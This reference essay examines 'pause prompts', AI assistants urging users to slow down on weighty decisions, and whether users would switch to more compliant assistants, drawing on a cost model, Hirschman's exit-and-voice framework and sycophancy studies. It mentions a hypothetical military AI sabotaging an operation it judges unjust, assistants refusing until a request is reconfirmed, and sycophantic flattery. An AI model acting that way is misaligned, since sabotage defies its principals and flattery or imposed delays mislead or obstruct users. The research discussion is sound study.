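# Switching to More Compliant AI Assistants to Avoid Being Urged to Pause

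## What pause prompts are, and the objection that people will leave

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Many people now use them for advice as well as drafting and coding. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that users were bringing it "deeply personal decisions". Some researchers want assistants to go beyond answering when a decision is weighty, by urging the person to wait, gather information or consult others, and then leaving the decision to them. Such a message is a pause prompt. The person, firm or government the assistant works for is the assistant's principal.

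An obvious objection to the proposal is that a principal who dislikes pause prompts can switch to an assistant that doesn't issue them, and the most powerful principals can do so most easily.

### Pause prompts, refusals and usage restrictions

Suppose an executive has to decide, in a meeting that is about to start, how to divide computing power among four teams, and asks an assistant for help. A pause prompt would be the assistant asking whether such a large decision belongs in that meeting, while offering to help either way.

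In a refusal, an assistant declines to do the task. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives an example in which a user wants tips for getting away with shoplifting and the ideal response is "I can't help with that." Waiting or consulting a colleague would not change the answer.

A usage restriction is a developer's contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of its model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, rules out any use of them for mass surveillance. The rule applies even if the assistant never mentions it, and the developer can enforce it by closing an account or ending a contract.

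Some behaviour falls between these categories. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) lists ways an assistant's conduct could affect events, including refusing a task unless the user confirms the request again later. That imposes a delay, while a pause prompt only recommends one. The paper also lists pushing back, in which the assistant gives reasons against a course of action but still completes the task if the user insists. Pushing back expresses disagreement about what to do, whereas a pause prompt concerns how and when the principal decides, so an assistant can issue one without a view on the right answer. The two often come in the same message, which makes it hard to tell what a user who complains about "pushback" is objecting to.

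### Why some researchers want them

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. They expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives, draft legislation and run whole organisations. They ask the reader to imagine AI systems as the closest advisers to Gorbachev, Churchill or Deng Xiaoping at the moments those leaders are remembered for. In one hypothetical case, a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country and tells her AI chief of staff to plan it. A sycophantic assistant praises the plan and gets to work, while a better one raises the major problems and checks that she has thought them through.

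The case is more pressing if events move quickly. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI and technical progress accelerates sharply. People revise their aims slowly, through argument, experience and seeing how earlier choices turned out. If events move much faster than that, a leader may commit to something irreversible because of aims that made sense in an earlier situation. MacAskill and Davidson therefore suggest that an AI adviser might recommend caution on irreversible decisions and point out when a choice closes off later ones. They also want assistants to encourage users to think carefully about their values.

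People may also come to rely more on AI advice at the same time. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) argues that people may need AI advice just to understand what is happening, and that those who rely on it more may do better and gain outsized influence. If so, the behaviour of a few assistants would affect many important decisions. All of this is forecast, and the case for pause prompts is weaker if AI advice stays marginal or progress stays gradual.

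### Forethought's draft text

The April 2026 note is the most direct treatment of pause prompts. Its author describes it as exploratory, the product of a couple of days' work, with very tentative conclusions. The author invented situations in which someone asks an AI for advice on an important decision, wrote down the advice they hoped to see, and compared it with the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

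This exercise produced a draft passage for a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Under the draft, the assistant advises and leaves the decision to the user. When a user presents a choice as binary, the assistant should point to intermediate options and to ways of getting more information or help. It may mention biases, described as ones anyone in that position would face. For unusually consequential decisions, it may ask whether the user should decide this quickly, alone, and with only the information they have now.

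The draft limits these prompts, because constant questioning would be annoying. The assistant should answer a clear question that comes with enough context. Forethought's test for a reframing is "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" Including hindsight allows some prompts that irritate at first, whereas a test of present gratitude would allow only those a principal already welcomes. Yet the draft also has the assistant drop a reframing it expects the user to find frustrating, but treats higher stakes and a narrower frame as reasons to step back anyway. It has no rule for the principal the objection is about, who is impatient and also making a momentous decision.

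The draft is firmer on disagreement. The assistant should state its view and its reason without lecturing, then move on. If the user still wants help, the assistant should give it, since the decision belongs to the user, unless helping would break the assistant's rules against causing harm.

The author found that assistants of the time often fell short of this standard, analysing the question as posed in detail even where they lacked the context to do it well. In one test case, the chief executive of a leading AI company had a safety team that had found worrying but inconclusive signs in a new model and wanted to pause development, while rivals apparently pressed on. In the author's preferred answer, the assistant suggests a 90-day pause with stated criteria for resuming, direct contact with the rival executives, and a role for the board and outside auditors, and asks the chief executive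 to name in advance the conditions under which they would stop. The author rated the real answers "fairly bad" because they mostly analysed the strategy and rarely challenged the process.

The evidence is slight. One person wrote the questions and ideal answers for four scenarios and judged the results by impression. Only two scenarios (the chief executive's dilemma and the division of computing power) are mainly about whether the process suits the decision. The other two, a legislative aide choosing health bills and a product manager thinking of a new career, mostly test whether the assistant raises a benefit to society that the user left out, and the author judged those answers more favorably. The exercise is enough to show that the assistants of early 2026 did not reliably issue pause prompts, but it provides no evidence about how users would respond to them.

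### The compute-allocation dialogue

Forethought's most developed example is a scripted conversation with a senior executive at OpenAI. The executive is about to meet the heads of the evaluations, capabilities, product and alignment teams, each of which wants more computing power for the next three months. The alignment team works on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In the scenario, AI already does most of the mental work that staff used to do, so giving a team more computing power amounts to giving it more staff. The executive asks how to decide and how to handle the meeting.

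The assistant's first reply is a pause prompt. The assistant says the stakes are higher than in past compute decisions, questions whether the most persuasive speaker in a meeting should decide the outcome, and suggests a more structured process. It then asks whether the executive can change the meeting's format or needs advice on the allocation under the current format.

The executive declines to slow down because the meeting has been scheduled for a while, delay would be annoying, and there is no time for a long process. The assistant accepts this at once. It recommends a meaningful increase for alignment and discloses that the recommendation rests partly on benefits to society beyond OpenAI's near-term priorities. It also keeps a smaller version of part of its original prompt, suggesting that the executive could decide today and tell the team leads that the process needs another look.

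In the last exchange, the executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to present a minimal allocation to that team. The assistant replies that many experts, including some of OpenAI's own leaders, take the risks seriously. It asks whether the executive's decision should give weight to their views, then supplies the presentation.

So the executive gets everything they asked for after some reading and one extra message, without ever pausing. At most, the assistant's interventions mean that the executive makes the choice after hearing that it is a large one and that informed colleagues would object. The dialogue shows that a pause prompt has little force by design, but it can't show whether a real executive would put up with being questioned at each turn, because the author wrote both parts.

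### What developers have deployed

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI announced two relevant changes to ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). From that day, users in long sessions would see a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?" above a button marked "Keep chatting". OpenAI also wrote that new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would follow soon. When a user asks, for example, whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. This second change comes close to offering ordinary users what Forethought later proposed for leaders.

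*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) confirms that the break reminders remained, alongside better recognition of distress and wider access to crisis hotlines. Its list of changes does not include the behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, and OpenAI's announcements on teenage users in July and August 2026 don't report that behaviour as launched either. Its status is unconfirmed, since OpenAI may have included it in a model update without announcing it.

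Some evidence suggests that one part of the pause prompt, the recommendation to talk to a human, can weaken from one model to the next. *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025), an opinion column in The Star, reports a test by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of the AI company Hugging Face. When users shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 recommended talking to a human half as often as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The test covered emotional support, not advice on decisions, and it predates OpenAI's October changes.

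OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. In July 2026, it announced more frequent break reminders for them in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), a separate version of ChatGPT for under-18s followed in August, with a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Quiet Hours", which make ChatGPT unavailable rather than prompting a break. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the deployed feature closest to a pause prompt. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, ChatGPT can steer them towards a mode that works through the problem step by step. This feature responds to the content of the request, whereas break reminders depend on time.

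Other developers offer milder versions. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has break reminders and quiet hours in beta, which users can choose to turn on. Neither is "a hard lock", according to its help page *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. In *Microsoft Copilot now reminds you to take a break from AI* (2026), a Windows Latest reporter describes seeing a similar pop-up after several hours with Microsoft's assistant, with a button to dismiss it. The reporter liked the reminder, resumed after five minutes, and knew of no one else who had reported seeing it.

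These companies adopted the reminders without being legally required to, so developers will evidently accept a little friction in their products. But unlike pause prompts, break reminders respond to time spent rather than to what is at stake, so a chief executive could settle a merger in a four-minute exchange without seeing one.

### The objection in premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Pause prompts cost the principal something.
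2. Assistants without that cost exist, or soon will.
3. Principals who dislike the cost can reach those assistants.
4. The most powerful principals can reach them most easily.
5. So pause prompts fail where they matter most.

Premise 1 concerns friction, which is the time, effort or annoyance that an assistant's behaviour adds to a task. For the executive in Forethought's dialogue, that means reading a few paragraphs, or postponing a meeting if they take the advice.

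Premise 2 concerns compliant assistants, which carry out requests with little or no questioning. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a military model that sabotages an operation it judges unjust, leading the government to replace it with a competitor's model that purely follows instructions. This illustrates how a customer might switch to a compliant model, but sabotage is a far graver provocation than a pause prompt, so we can infer little from the case about how much friction would cause a switch.

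Under premise 3, the principal has an exit option, meaning they can get the same help from an assistant that adds less friction. The simplest alternative is a rival company's product. Another is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Fine-tuning such a model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, could remove its pause prompts. Sometimes the principal does not need to switch at all, because OpenAI lets users and developers override many of its models' default behaviours by instruction, and a pause prompt set as one of those defaults would disappear on request. In partial switching, a principal keeps the usual assistant but takes particular questions to another.

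Switching cost covers everything involved in moving to another assistant, including software integration, staff retraining, approvals and lost history. The alternative may also be weaker, and the capability gap is how far behind it is, often measured in months of progress. Premise 3 holds for a given principal when the friction outweighs both the switching cost and the capability gap. Even then, a principal who could leave might stay, and the conclusion requires that principals actually leave. MacAskill and Davidson doubt that they would. They write that users might find encouragement to reflect mildly annoying, "but not nearly enough to switch to a different AI".

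Premise 4 turns a leak into a failure, because it matters who leaves as well as how many. Stake-weighted coverage expresses this. It is the share of weighty decisions still exposed to pause prompts, with each principal counted by how much their decisions affect others. If principal *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and a fraction *cᵢ* of that principal's weighty decisions remains exposed, then

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

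Partial switching puts *cᵢ* between 0 and 1. In a group of a hundred principals, ninety-nine might have a weight of 1 and one, say a head of government, a weight of 99. If only the head of government leaves, 99 per cent of principals still receive pause prompts, but stake-weighted coverage falls to 50 per cent.

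## The choice between pausing, dismissing the prompt and leaving

Coverage falls when principals leave, but a principal who gets an unwelcome prompt can also pause as the assistant suggests, dismiss the suggestion and carry on, or take that one question to another assistant. The model below is this reference's own illustration of how a principal might choose. Its numbers are hypothetical, so it can show what the objection depends on but can't predict how many people would leave.

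### Four options and what they cost

All costs are in minutes per prompted decision, meaning a decision on which the assistant would urge a pause.

- Pausing costs *f − b*, where *f* is the friction of the pause and *b* is its benefit as the principal sees it. If someone thinks an hour's delay will save them 40 minutes of trouble, pausing costs them 20 minutes. If *b* is larger than *f*, they are glad to pause.
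- Dismissing the prompt costs *d*, the time it takes to read it and tell the assistant to go on.
- Asking another assistant this one question costs *s*, which includes explaining the situation again. This is partial switching.
- Leaving altogether costs *(S + G)/N*. *S* is the switching cost, *G* is the total cost of working with a weaker model over some period, and *N* is the number of prompted decisions in that period.

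The principal takes the cheapest option available:

cost per prompted decision = min{ *f − b*, *d*, *s*, *(S + G)/N* }

Leaving is the only option whose burden the principal can spread over many decisions, so more frequent prompts make it more attractive even if no single prompt becomes more annoying. This holds best when the assistant prompts more often for the same amount of work. If *N* rises because the principal uses the assistant more, *G* rises too, since a weaker model also does worse on the extra work. If the replacement is just as good, *G* is zero.

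### A person and a firm

Suppose someone asks an assistant to write a resignation letter, and it suggests sleeping on the decision. They think waiting would be as bad as losing an hour. Dismissing the suggestion takes half a minute, and asking another assistant takes two minutes. Switching assistants permanently would take ten hours, or six minutes for each of the 100 such suggestions they expect to receive. Dismissing the suggestion loses them the least, so they do that and stay.

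Suppose the assistant goes beyond a pause prompt and refuses to write the letter until the next morning. The person can no longer dismiss the delay, so the easiest option is to put the request to another assistant, which takes two minutes. They keep using the original assistant for everything else.

A firm can face a harder choice if its assistant imposes a review that staff can't skip and its security rules forbid them to use any other assistant. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes more than it saves, and replacing the assistant would take 4,000 hours in total. That is 24 minutes per review if the firm expects 10,000 reviews, but only 12 if it expects 20,000. The firm therefore saves time by switching only if it expects more than 12,000 reviews.

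| Case | Pause | Dismiss | Ask elsewhere | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dismissible prompt | 60 min | 0.5 min | 2 min | 6 min | Dismiss |
| Person, imposed wait | 60 min | unavailable | 2 min | 6 min | Ask elsewhere |
| Firm, 10,000 reviews | 20 min | unavailable | unavailable | 24 min | Pause |
| Firm, 20,000 reviews | 20 min | unavailable | unavailable | 12 min | Leave |

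The firm leaves because of the number of reviews, so a developer could keep its business by requiring fewer. If the assistant required reviews for only the 50 largest decisions, leaving would take 80 hours per decision, and few firms would spend that long to avoid a short delay. MacAskill and Davidson similarly argue that situations such as constitutional crises are too rare for market pressure to directly shape how an AI behaves in them.

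The rarity of delays does less to prevent switching when each one is very harmful. A government in a crisis might value a lost day at far more than 80 hours of staff time, so a single imposed wait could justify replacing the supplier.

### Why both easy and strict prompts have problems

A prompt that takes half a minute to dismiss gives almost nobody a reason to leave. It also does little to stop someone who has already made up their mind. MacAskill and Davidson concede that a user who really wants to grab power through unethical means will typically ignore pushback or instruct the AI to act differently. An imposed wait might work better on such a person because it gives them time to reconsider, even if they don't want it. But they can no longer carry on by simply dismissing the prompt, so asking another assistant or leaving becomes more attractive.

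Hospitals have tried both approaches in the software that doctors use to order drugs. As *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains, a "soft stop" shows a warning that the doctor usually only has to acknowledge. A "hard stop" blocks the order, sometimes until the doctor takes a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist.

Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, according to a finding by van der Sijs and colleagues cited in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Many alerts weren't clinically relevant, so some overrides were probably justified. The review also describes an alert that was difficult to override (a "near hard stop") and led to clinically important delays in treatment. A strict prompt can therefore do harm even when nobody leaves for another assistant,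 because sometimes the person is right to hurry.

Doctors can't usually replace their hospital's software, but they may not use it as intended. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes how users bypass the steps a system imposes when they feel that the system constrains their work. Users of an AI assistant might similarly split a large decision into small questions that don't trigger a review. The cost model doesn't list this separately, but it amounts to a hidden way of dismissing the prompt.

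### When a prompt can work without driving people away

There is a middle range if a prompt can change some principals' minds without driving the others away. Before reading the prompt, the principal sees too little benefit in a pause to want one. Reading it must raise *b*, the perceived benefit, enough to make pausing the best option. If the prompt fails to persuade, dismissing it must still be less burdensome than asking elsewhere or leaving.

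In the resignation case, the assistant might point out that the person will lose a bonus by resigning before the end of the month, which could make an hour's delay worthwhile. Suppose one prompt in 20 has such an effect and the person dismisses the other 19 in half a minute each. Then 5 per cent of the decisions change, and the person has no reason to switch assistants. If the assistant instead required three minutes of questions before helping, it might change more minds, but anyone who expected the questions to be useless could save a minute by using another assistant. A person who remembers earlier prompts that saved them from mistakes would tolerate a longer delay.

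The medical evidence suggests that such a range can exist. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reports that drug alerts were associated with 22 per cent fewer prescription errors. Immunisation alerts raised the number of immunisations given by 12 per cent at well-child visits and 22 per cent at sick-child visits. So alerts can improve decisions even though clinicians override a large share of them. However, a pause prompt that reads only "this is a big decision" would probably persuade fewer people, because it gives the principal much less information than a drug alert, which gives a trained reader a specific fact about a specific patient.

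Evidence from AI chatbots comes from a more similar setting but involves less consequential decisions. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward versions of it, and without AI. All six versions increased workload, frustration and the time taken, but they also strengthened participants' sense that the writing was their own.

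The version most like a pause prompt replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises. It added almost three minutes to a task that took just over three with the ordinary chatbot, but participants' average score for recalling what they had written roughly doubled. One participant found the questions helpful because they suggested what to think about. Another already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, so the questions were only an obstacle. In the cost model, *f* was similar for both participants but *b* differed.

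A gentler version asked users to draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. It raised frustration the least, and many participants liked being asked for their own view first. But it was the only version that did not significantly improve recall. This comparison suggests that less frustrating prompts may be less effective, although the study was small and the two versions differed in several ways.

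Participants also tried to avoid the frictions. When the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded theirs with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Another participant, when the reply kept disappearing behind a timer, "just wrote it myself". Writing without AI was often sensible, since it was faster on average than using any of the six versions. The study can't show how many people would have switched chatbots, because the researchers told participants which one to use and paid them to take part. Chen and Gero conclude that users who are motivated enough can avoid most frictions, and they suggest designing ones that people will choose to leave on.

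Explaining prompts better and targeting them more carefully could widen the middle range. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a study of how AI assistants phrase their help when people evaluate information, recommends making sure users understand why they are being asked to reconsider and how to proceed. It warns that poorly targeted friction frustrates users instead of making them reflect, and suggests direct answers for factual claims and a more contemplative style for high-stakes topics. In the cost model, a clear reason raises *b*, and reserving prompts for weighty decisions lowers *N*.

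When MacAskill and Davidson say that mild annoyance wouldn't make users switch, they are in effect claiming that the middle range exists. They offer prompts to pause as one example of a design choice that could bring a large social benefit at little cost to the developer. Their claim is plausible for brief, dismissible prompts, but they present no data for it, and users' measured preferences are a separate question. They also weigh the annoyance only against the trouble of changing assistants, when many users could keep their assistant and take a particular question elsewhere.

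Leaving is easy for some people. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed AI chat users in late 2025 and found that 82.4 per cent of 170 active users used at least two assistants. They conclude that switching costs are negligible. Their result is better evidence that *s* is low than that *S* is. Someone with two assistants can easily put a question to the other one, but a firm that has built its software around one assistant may still find it expensive to move. The survey also recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks, so it probably overstates how many ordinary users have a second assistant.

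### Complaining instead of leaving

A dissatisfied principal can also try to get the assistant changed. The economist Albert Hirschman called this option "voice" and made it central to his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. Voice means complaining or otherwise pressing for improvement, while "exit" means taking one's business elsewhere.

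Negotiating with the developer could change the firm's decision in the case above. With 20,000 reviews to come, pausing would take almost 6,700 hours and leaving would take 4,000. If the firm could persuade the developer to make the prompts dismissible with 200 hours of negotiation, that would add 0.6 minutes per review. Including half a minute for each dismissal, the total would be 1.1 minutes per review, compared with 12 for leaving. The developer has reason to listen because the firm would otherwise leave. With 10,000 reviews, the threat to leave would be weaker because staying would take less time than leaving.

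Hirschman's follow-up article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980, first published in 1974), explains why business customers may prefer complaining to leaving. Hirschman writes that his book had too readily assumed that customers could leave easily. A firm that buys a specialised input often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one. A company that has adapted an AI assistant to its own work is in much the same position.

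Voice also gives the supplier better information. Hirschman gives the example of day care, where neither parents nor providers may know exactly what good service looks like. A parent who complains can explain what went wrong, but one who quietly leaves tells the provider almost nothing. Developers of pause prompts have a similar problem, since nobody yet knows how often an assistant should interrupt a finance director or a minister. Complaints could help them identify the badly judged prompts. A developer learns even less from partial switching than from a cancelled account, because the subscription continues and only some of the user's questions disappear.

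Hirschman also argues that the customers who care most about quality are often the most effective at demanding improvements, but may be the first to leave when a better alternative exists. In his example, if the parents most concerned about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to press for change, and the remaining families may get a worse education as a result.

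The same could happen if busy, expert users are the first to abandon an assistant that interrupts them badly. The remaining users would rarely face important decisions or wouldn't mind the interruptions. Complaints would fall, and the developer might conclude that the prompts were working well even as they became less useful to the people who had left.

But customers who complain about pause prompts may also ask for the feature to be removed, which people who complain about schools usually don't do. Large customers might persuade a developer to drop the prompts for everyone. If they left instead, the developer might keep the prompts for the remaining users. So whether complaining helps depends on whether customers ask for better prompts or none at all.

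Market structure affects how many people complain. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets. They tested it with tweets to major US airlines and found that the number of tweets rose when quality fell. AI might be similar if a handful of companies provide the leading assistants, although a user with a second assistant open in another tab has less reason to complain than a passenger with few other flights to choose from.

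### Habit, loyalty and misjudged benefits

Under the cost model, principals compare their options and choose the least burdensome. But habit can keep them with an assistant even when leaving would save time. Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. They attribute this to habit and a tendency to stay with the default. People who have tried more assistants may also be harder to please, so the difference is only weak evidence that habit would stop someone who disliked pause prompts from leaving.

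Hirschman's third term, loyalty, means an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave and more willing to try voice first. A user who trusts an assistant after years of good advice might tolerate an interruption that would annoy them in a new product. Resentment can make people quicker to leave, and a leader who feels patronised might pay far more to replace an assistant than the lost minutes would justify.

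A more serious omission from the cost model is that principals may misjudge how much a pause would help. The model uses the benefit they perceive, which can be far below the real one. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of friction in AI-assisted design, describes a participant who copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, yet rejected outright the friction meant to reduce such overreliance. One participant in a low-stakes creative task is weak evidence, but an overconfident leader could similarly see almost no value in waiting. They would dismiss a mild prompt and resent a strict one, even if a day's delay would have prevented a disaster.

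Experience might correct the error when people make a decision often and see the results quickly. It is less likely to do so for a merger or a military operation, where the leader may face the choice only once and never learn what would have happened after a pause. Committing in advance to a pause could help, because the leader would agree to it before becoming attached to a plan.

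## What users choose, and how developers respond

MacAskill and Davidson's claim that mild annoyance won't drive users away is hard to check, because no published experiment seems to have let people choose between an assistant that issues pause prompts and one that doesn't. Most of the nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their actions. Sycophantic assistants offer approval as well as compliance, and people who prefer them may want the approval more than they want to avoid questions. These experiments therefore probably overstate what a developer would lose by adding an occasional pause prompt.

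### Flattery compared with disapproval

People say they would go back to an assistant that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real past conflict with another person over eight rounds with an AI model. The researchers randomly gave them either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Participants rated how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, and the average rating was 13 per cent higher for the sycophantic model. The gap was the same in an experiment where 804 people read a single AI reply about an imagined conflict.

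The 13 per cent figure is a difference between average ratings, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. It doesn't mean that 13 per cent more people came back, since participants in the experiment had no chance to return.

The disapproving model was also much harsher than a pause prompt. Its instructions for the live chats, published in an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". (The preprint covers only two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, but also gives 13 per cent for willingness to return. It reports that AI models endorse users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans do, where the 2026 version has 49 per cent.) The experiments had no neutral model for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies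 as approval. If so, an assistant that suggests sleeping on a decision without criticising it might keep much of the goodwill that the disapproving model lost.

The third experiment, which is not in the preprint, suggests that agreement is only one reason people return to an adviser. The researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply they read, though an AI had written all the replies. Believing that a person had written the reply raised willingness to return about 70 per cent as much as flattery did.

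Flattery also made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, without their noticing. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had met disapproval. Yet participants judged both kinds of AI equally objective, according to *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's summary of the research. In the cost model, they misjudged *b*. Someone who can't tell that an assistant has made them reconsider won't count that in its favour when choosing between assistants.

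### A free choice among three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reported five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In the last, 500 US adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled assistants. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the sycophantic one.

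All three assistants ran on the same underlying model, so participants could switch easily and without losing capability. Even so, 227 people, or 45 per cent, didn't choose the flattering assistant. The paper's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the choices depart from an even split, fits only one division of this group between the other two assistants, with 125 people choosing one and 102 the other. At least 102 people, about a fifth of all participants, therefore wanted to keep talking to the assistant that argued with them.

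People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Pause prompts might therefore be acceptable to these users if the assistant first shows that it has understood the situation. But partial switching could still happen, since a person might value one assistant's advice on most matters and still take a painful decision to another that feels more sympathetic.

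In another of the studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people one of three assistants for 12 conversations over three weeks. Participants found the sycophantic assistant more understanding and more helpful than the other two. But 84 per cent of those with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and drop-out didn't differ significantly between the three. Repeated challenges evidently didn't make people quit, at least when the researchers paid them for their time and added a $10 bonus for finishing. The participants couldn't switch assistants, much like employees whose firm has chosen one for them.

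A sycophantic assistant may also make people less inclined to consult others, which is something a pause prompt recommends. In a study of 592 people, those who had discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who had used a neutral one to feel that they had already talked it through enough. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort. The effects were small, but a user who switches to a sycophantic assistant may lose some human advice as well as the prompt to seek it.

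### Lower ratings, equally long conversations

Ratings and behaviour can conflict. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 200 people one of four assistants to discuss topics such as a four-day working week. The "objective" assistant was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, another had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

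Participants liked the objective assistant least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic assistant, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. Yet conversations with it averaged 3.57 exchanges, compared with 3.28 to 3.41 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The number of exchanges also varied little in a second study, in which 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four assistants. Participants in both studies were paid volunteers who couldn't switch assistants, so equal engagement is only weak evidence that they would have stayed with the objective one.

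Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. On one set of test questions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. It also sometimes gave way when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. It finished with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent for the objective assistant and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

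Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective assistant expressed it. The distinction matters for pause prompts, which need not involve any disagreement. A developer can reword the prompt if people mainly dislike a cool tone, but rewording will help much less if they dislike any response short of agreement.

### Users who want more pushback

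Some people switch assistants because theirs is too agreeable. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users who noticed flattery moved to a rival. One went to Grok, xAI's assistant, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Others learned to skip the compliments, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI at all.

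Many users tried to change the assistant they had. The researchers estimated from keyword counts that about 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user configured ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and reported that it now did so gently. Customisation can therefore add friction as well as remove it, so users who want to be slowed down don't have to wait for a developer to make that the default.

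These users would not necessarily welcome pause prompts, however. One complained that praise at the start of every reply got in the way and wanted ChatGPT just to answer the question. Such a user might find a suggestion to wait even more irritating than a compliment. Other users valued the affirmation, particularly during mental health crises or after trauma. The researchers estimated that positive and negative sentiment made up almost equal shares of the discussion, at about 10 and 9.5 per cent. People who post about flattery on a ChatGPT forum also probably care more about an assistant's manner than most users do.

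### Required use and drop-out

The clearest evidence that friction makes people leave comes from a trial in which they were free to do so. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, gave adults in Britain and the United States imaginary decisions designed to trigger common errors of judgement. Participants had either no AI help, an optional assistant, or an assistant they had to message at least once before answering each question. For some participants in the compulsory group, the assistant asked reflective questions instead of giving advice.

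| Condition | Completed attentively | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| Optional assistant | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Compulsory, gives advice | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Compulsory, asks reflective questions | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

BIT attributes the drop-out to the time and effort of compulsory use, including waits of up to ten seconds for each reply. Asking reflective questions instead of giving advice took no more time but lowered completion by another five percentage points. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly one to nine points for that difference. So the questions seem to have put some people off, but the compulsory step had a larger effect, as the cost model would predict.

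The reflective questions also did less to correct errors. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes the route that is more often on time, gets stuck behind a truck and has to choose a route for the next trip. Without AI, this bad luck raised the share of participants choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points. Compulsory advice cut that increase to 10 points, while the reflective questions made no significant difference. They did make people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent. BIT warns that several of these results could shrink or reverse because many more people left some groups than others. If the results hold up, a pause prompt should give the user a concrete reason to wait, since open-ended questions may drive users away without improving the decision.

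Quitting a survey about imaginary purchases and taxi routes is much easier than giving up a tool for work. The trial also provides little evidence about whether powerful people are the most likely to leave. Those who finished were less likely to have a job than those who quit, which might mean that busy people have less patience, but those who finished were also more likely to have an above-median income.

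Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added an extra click before participants could see a model's answers on certain topics. Participants consulted the model less on those topics, and their behaviour also changed on topics without the extra click. If pause prompts have similar side effects, a prompt reserved for major decisions could make people use the assistant less for ordinary tasks too.

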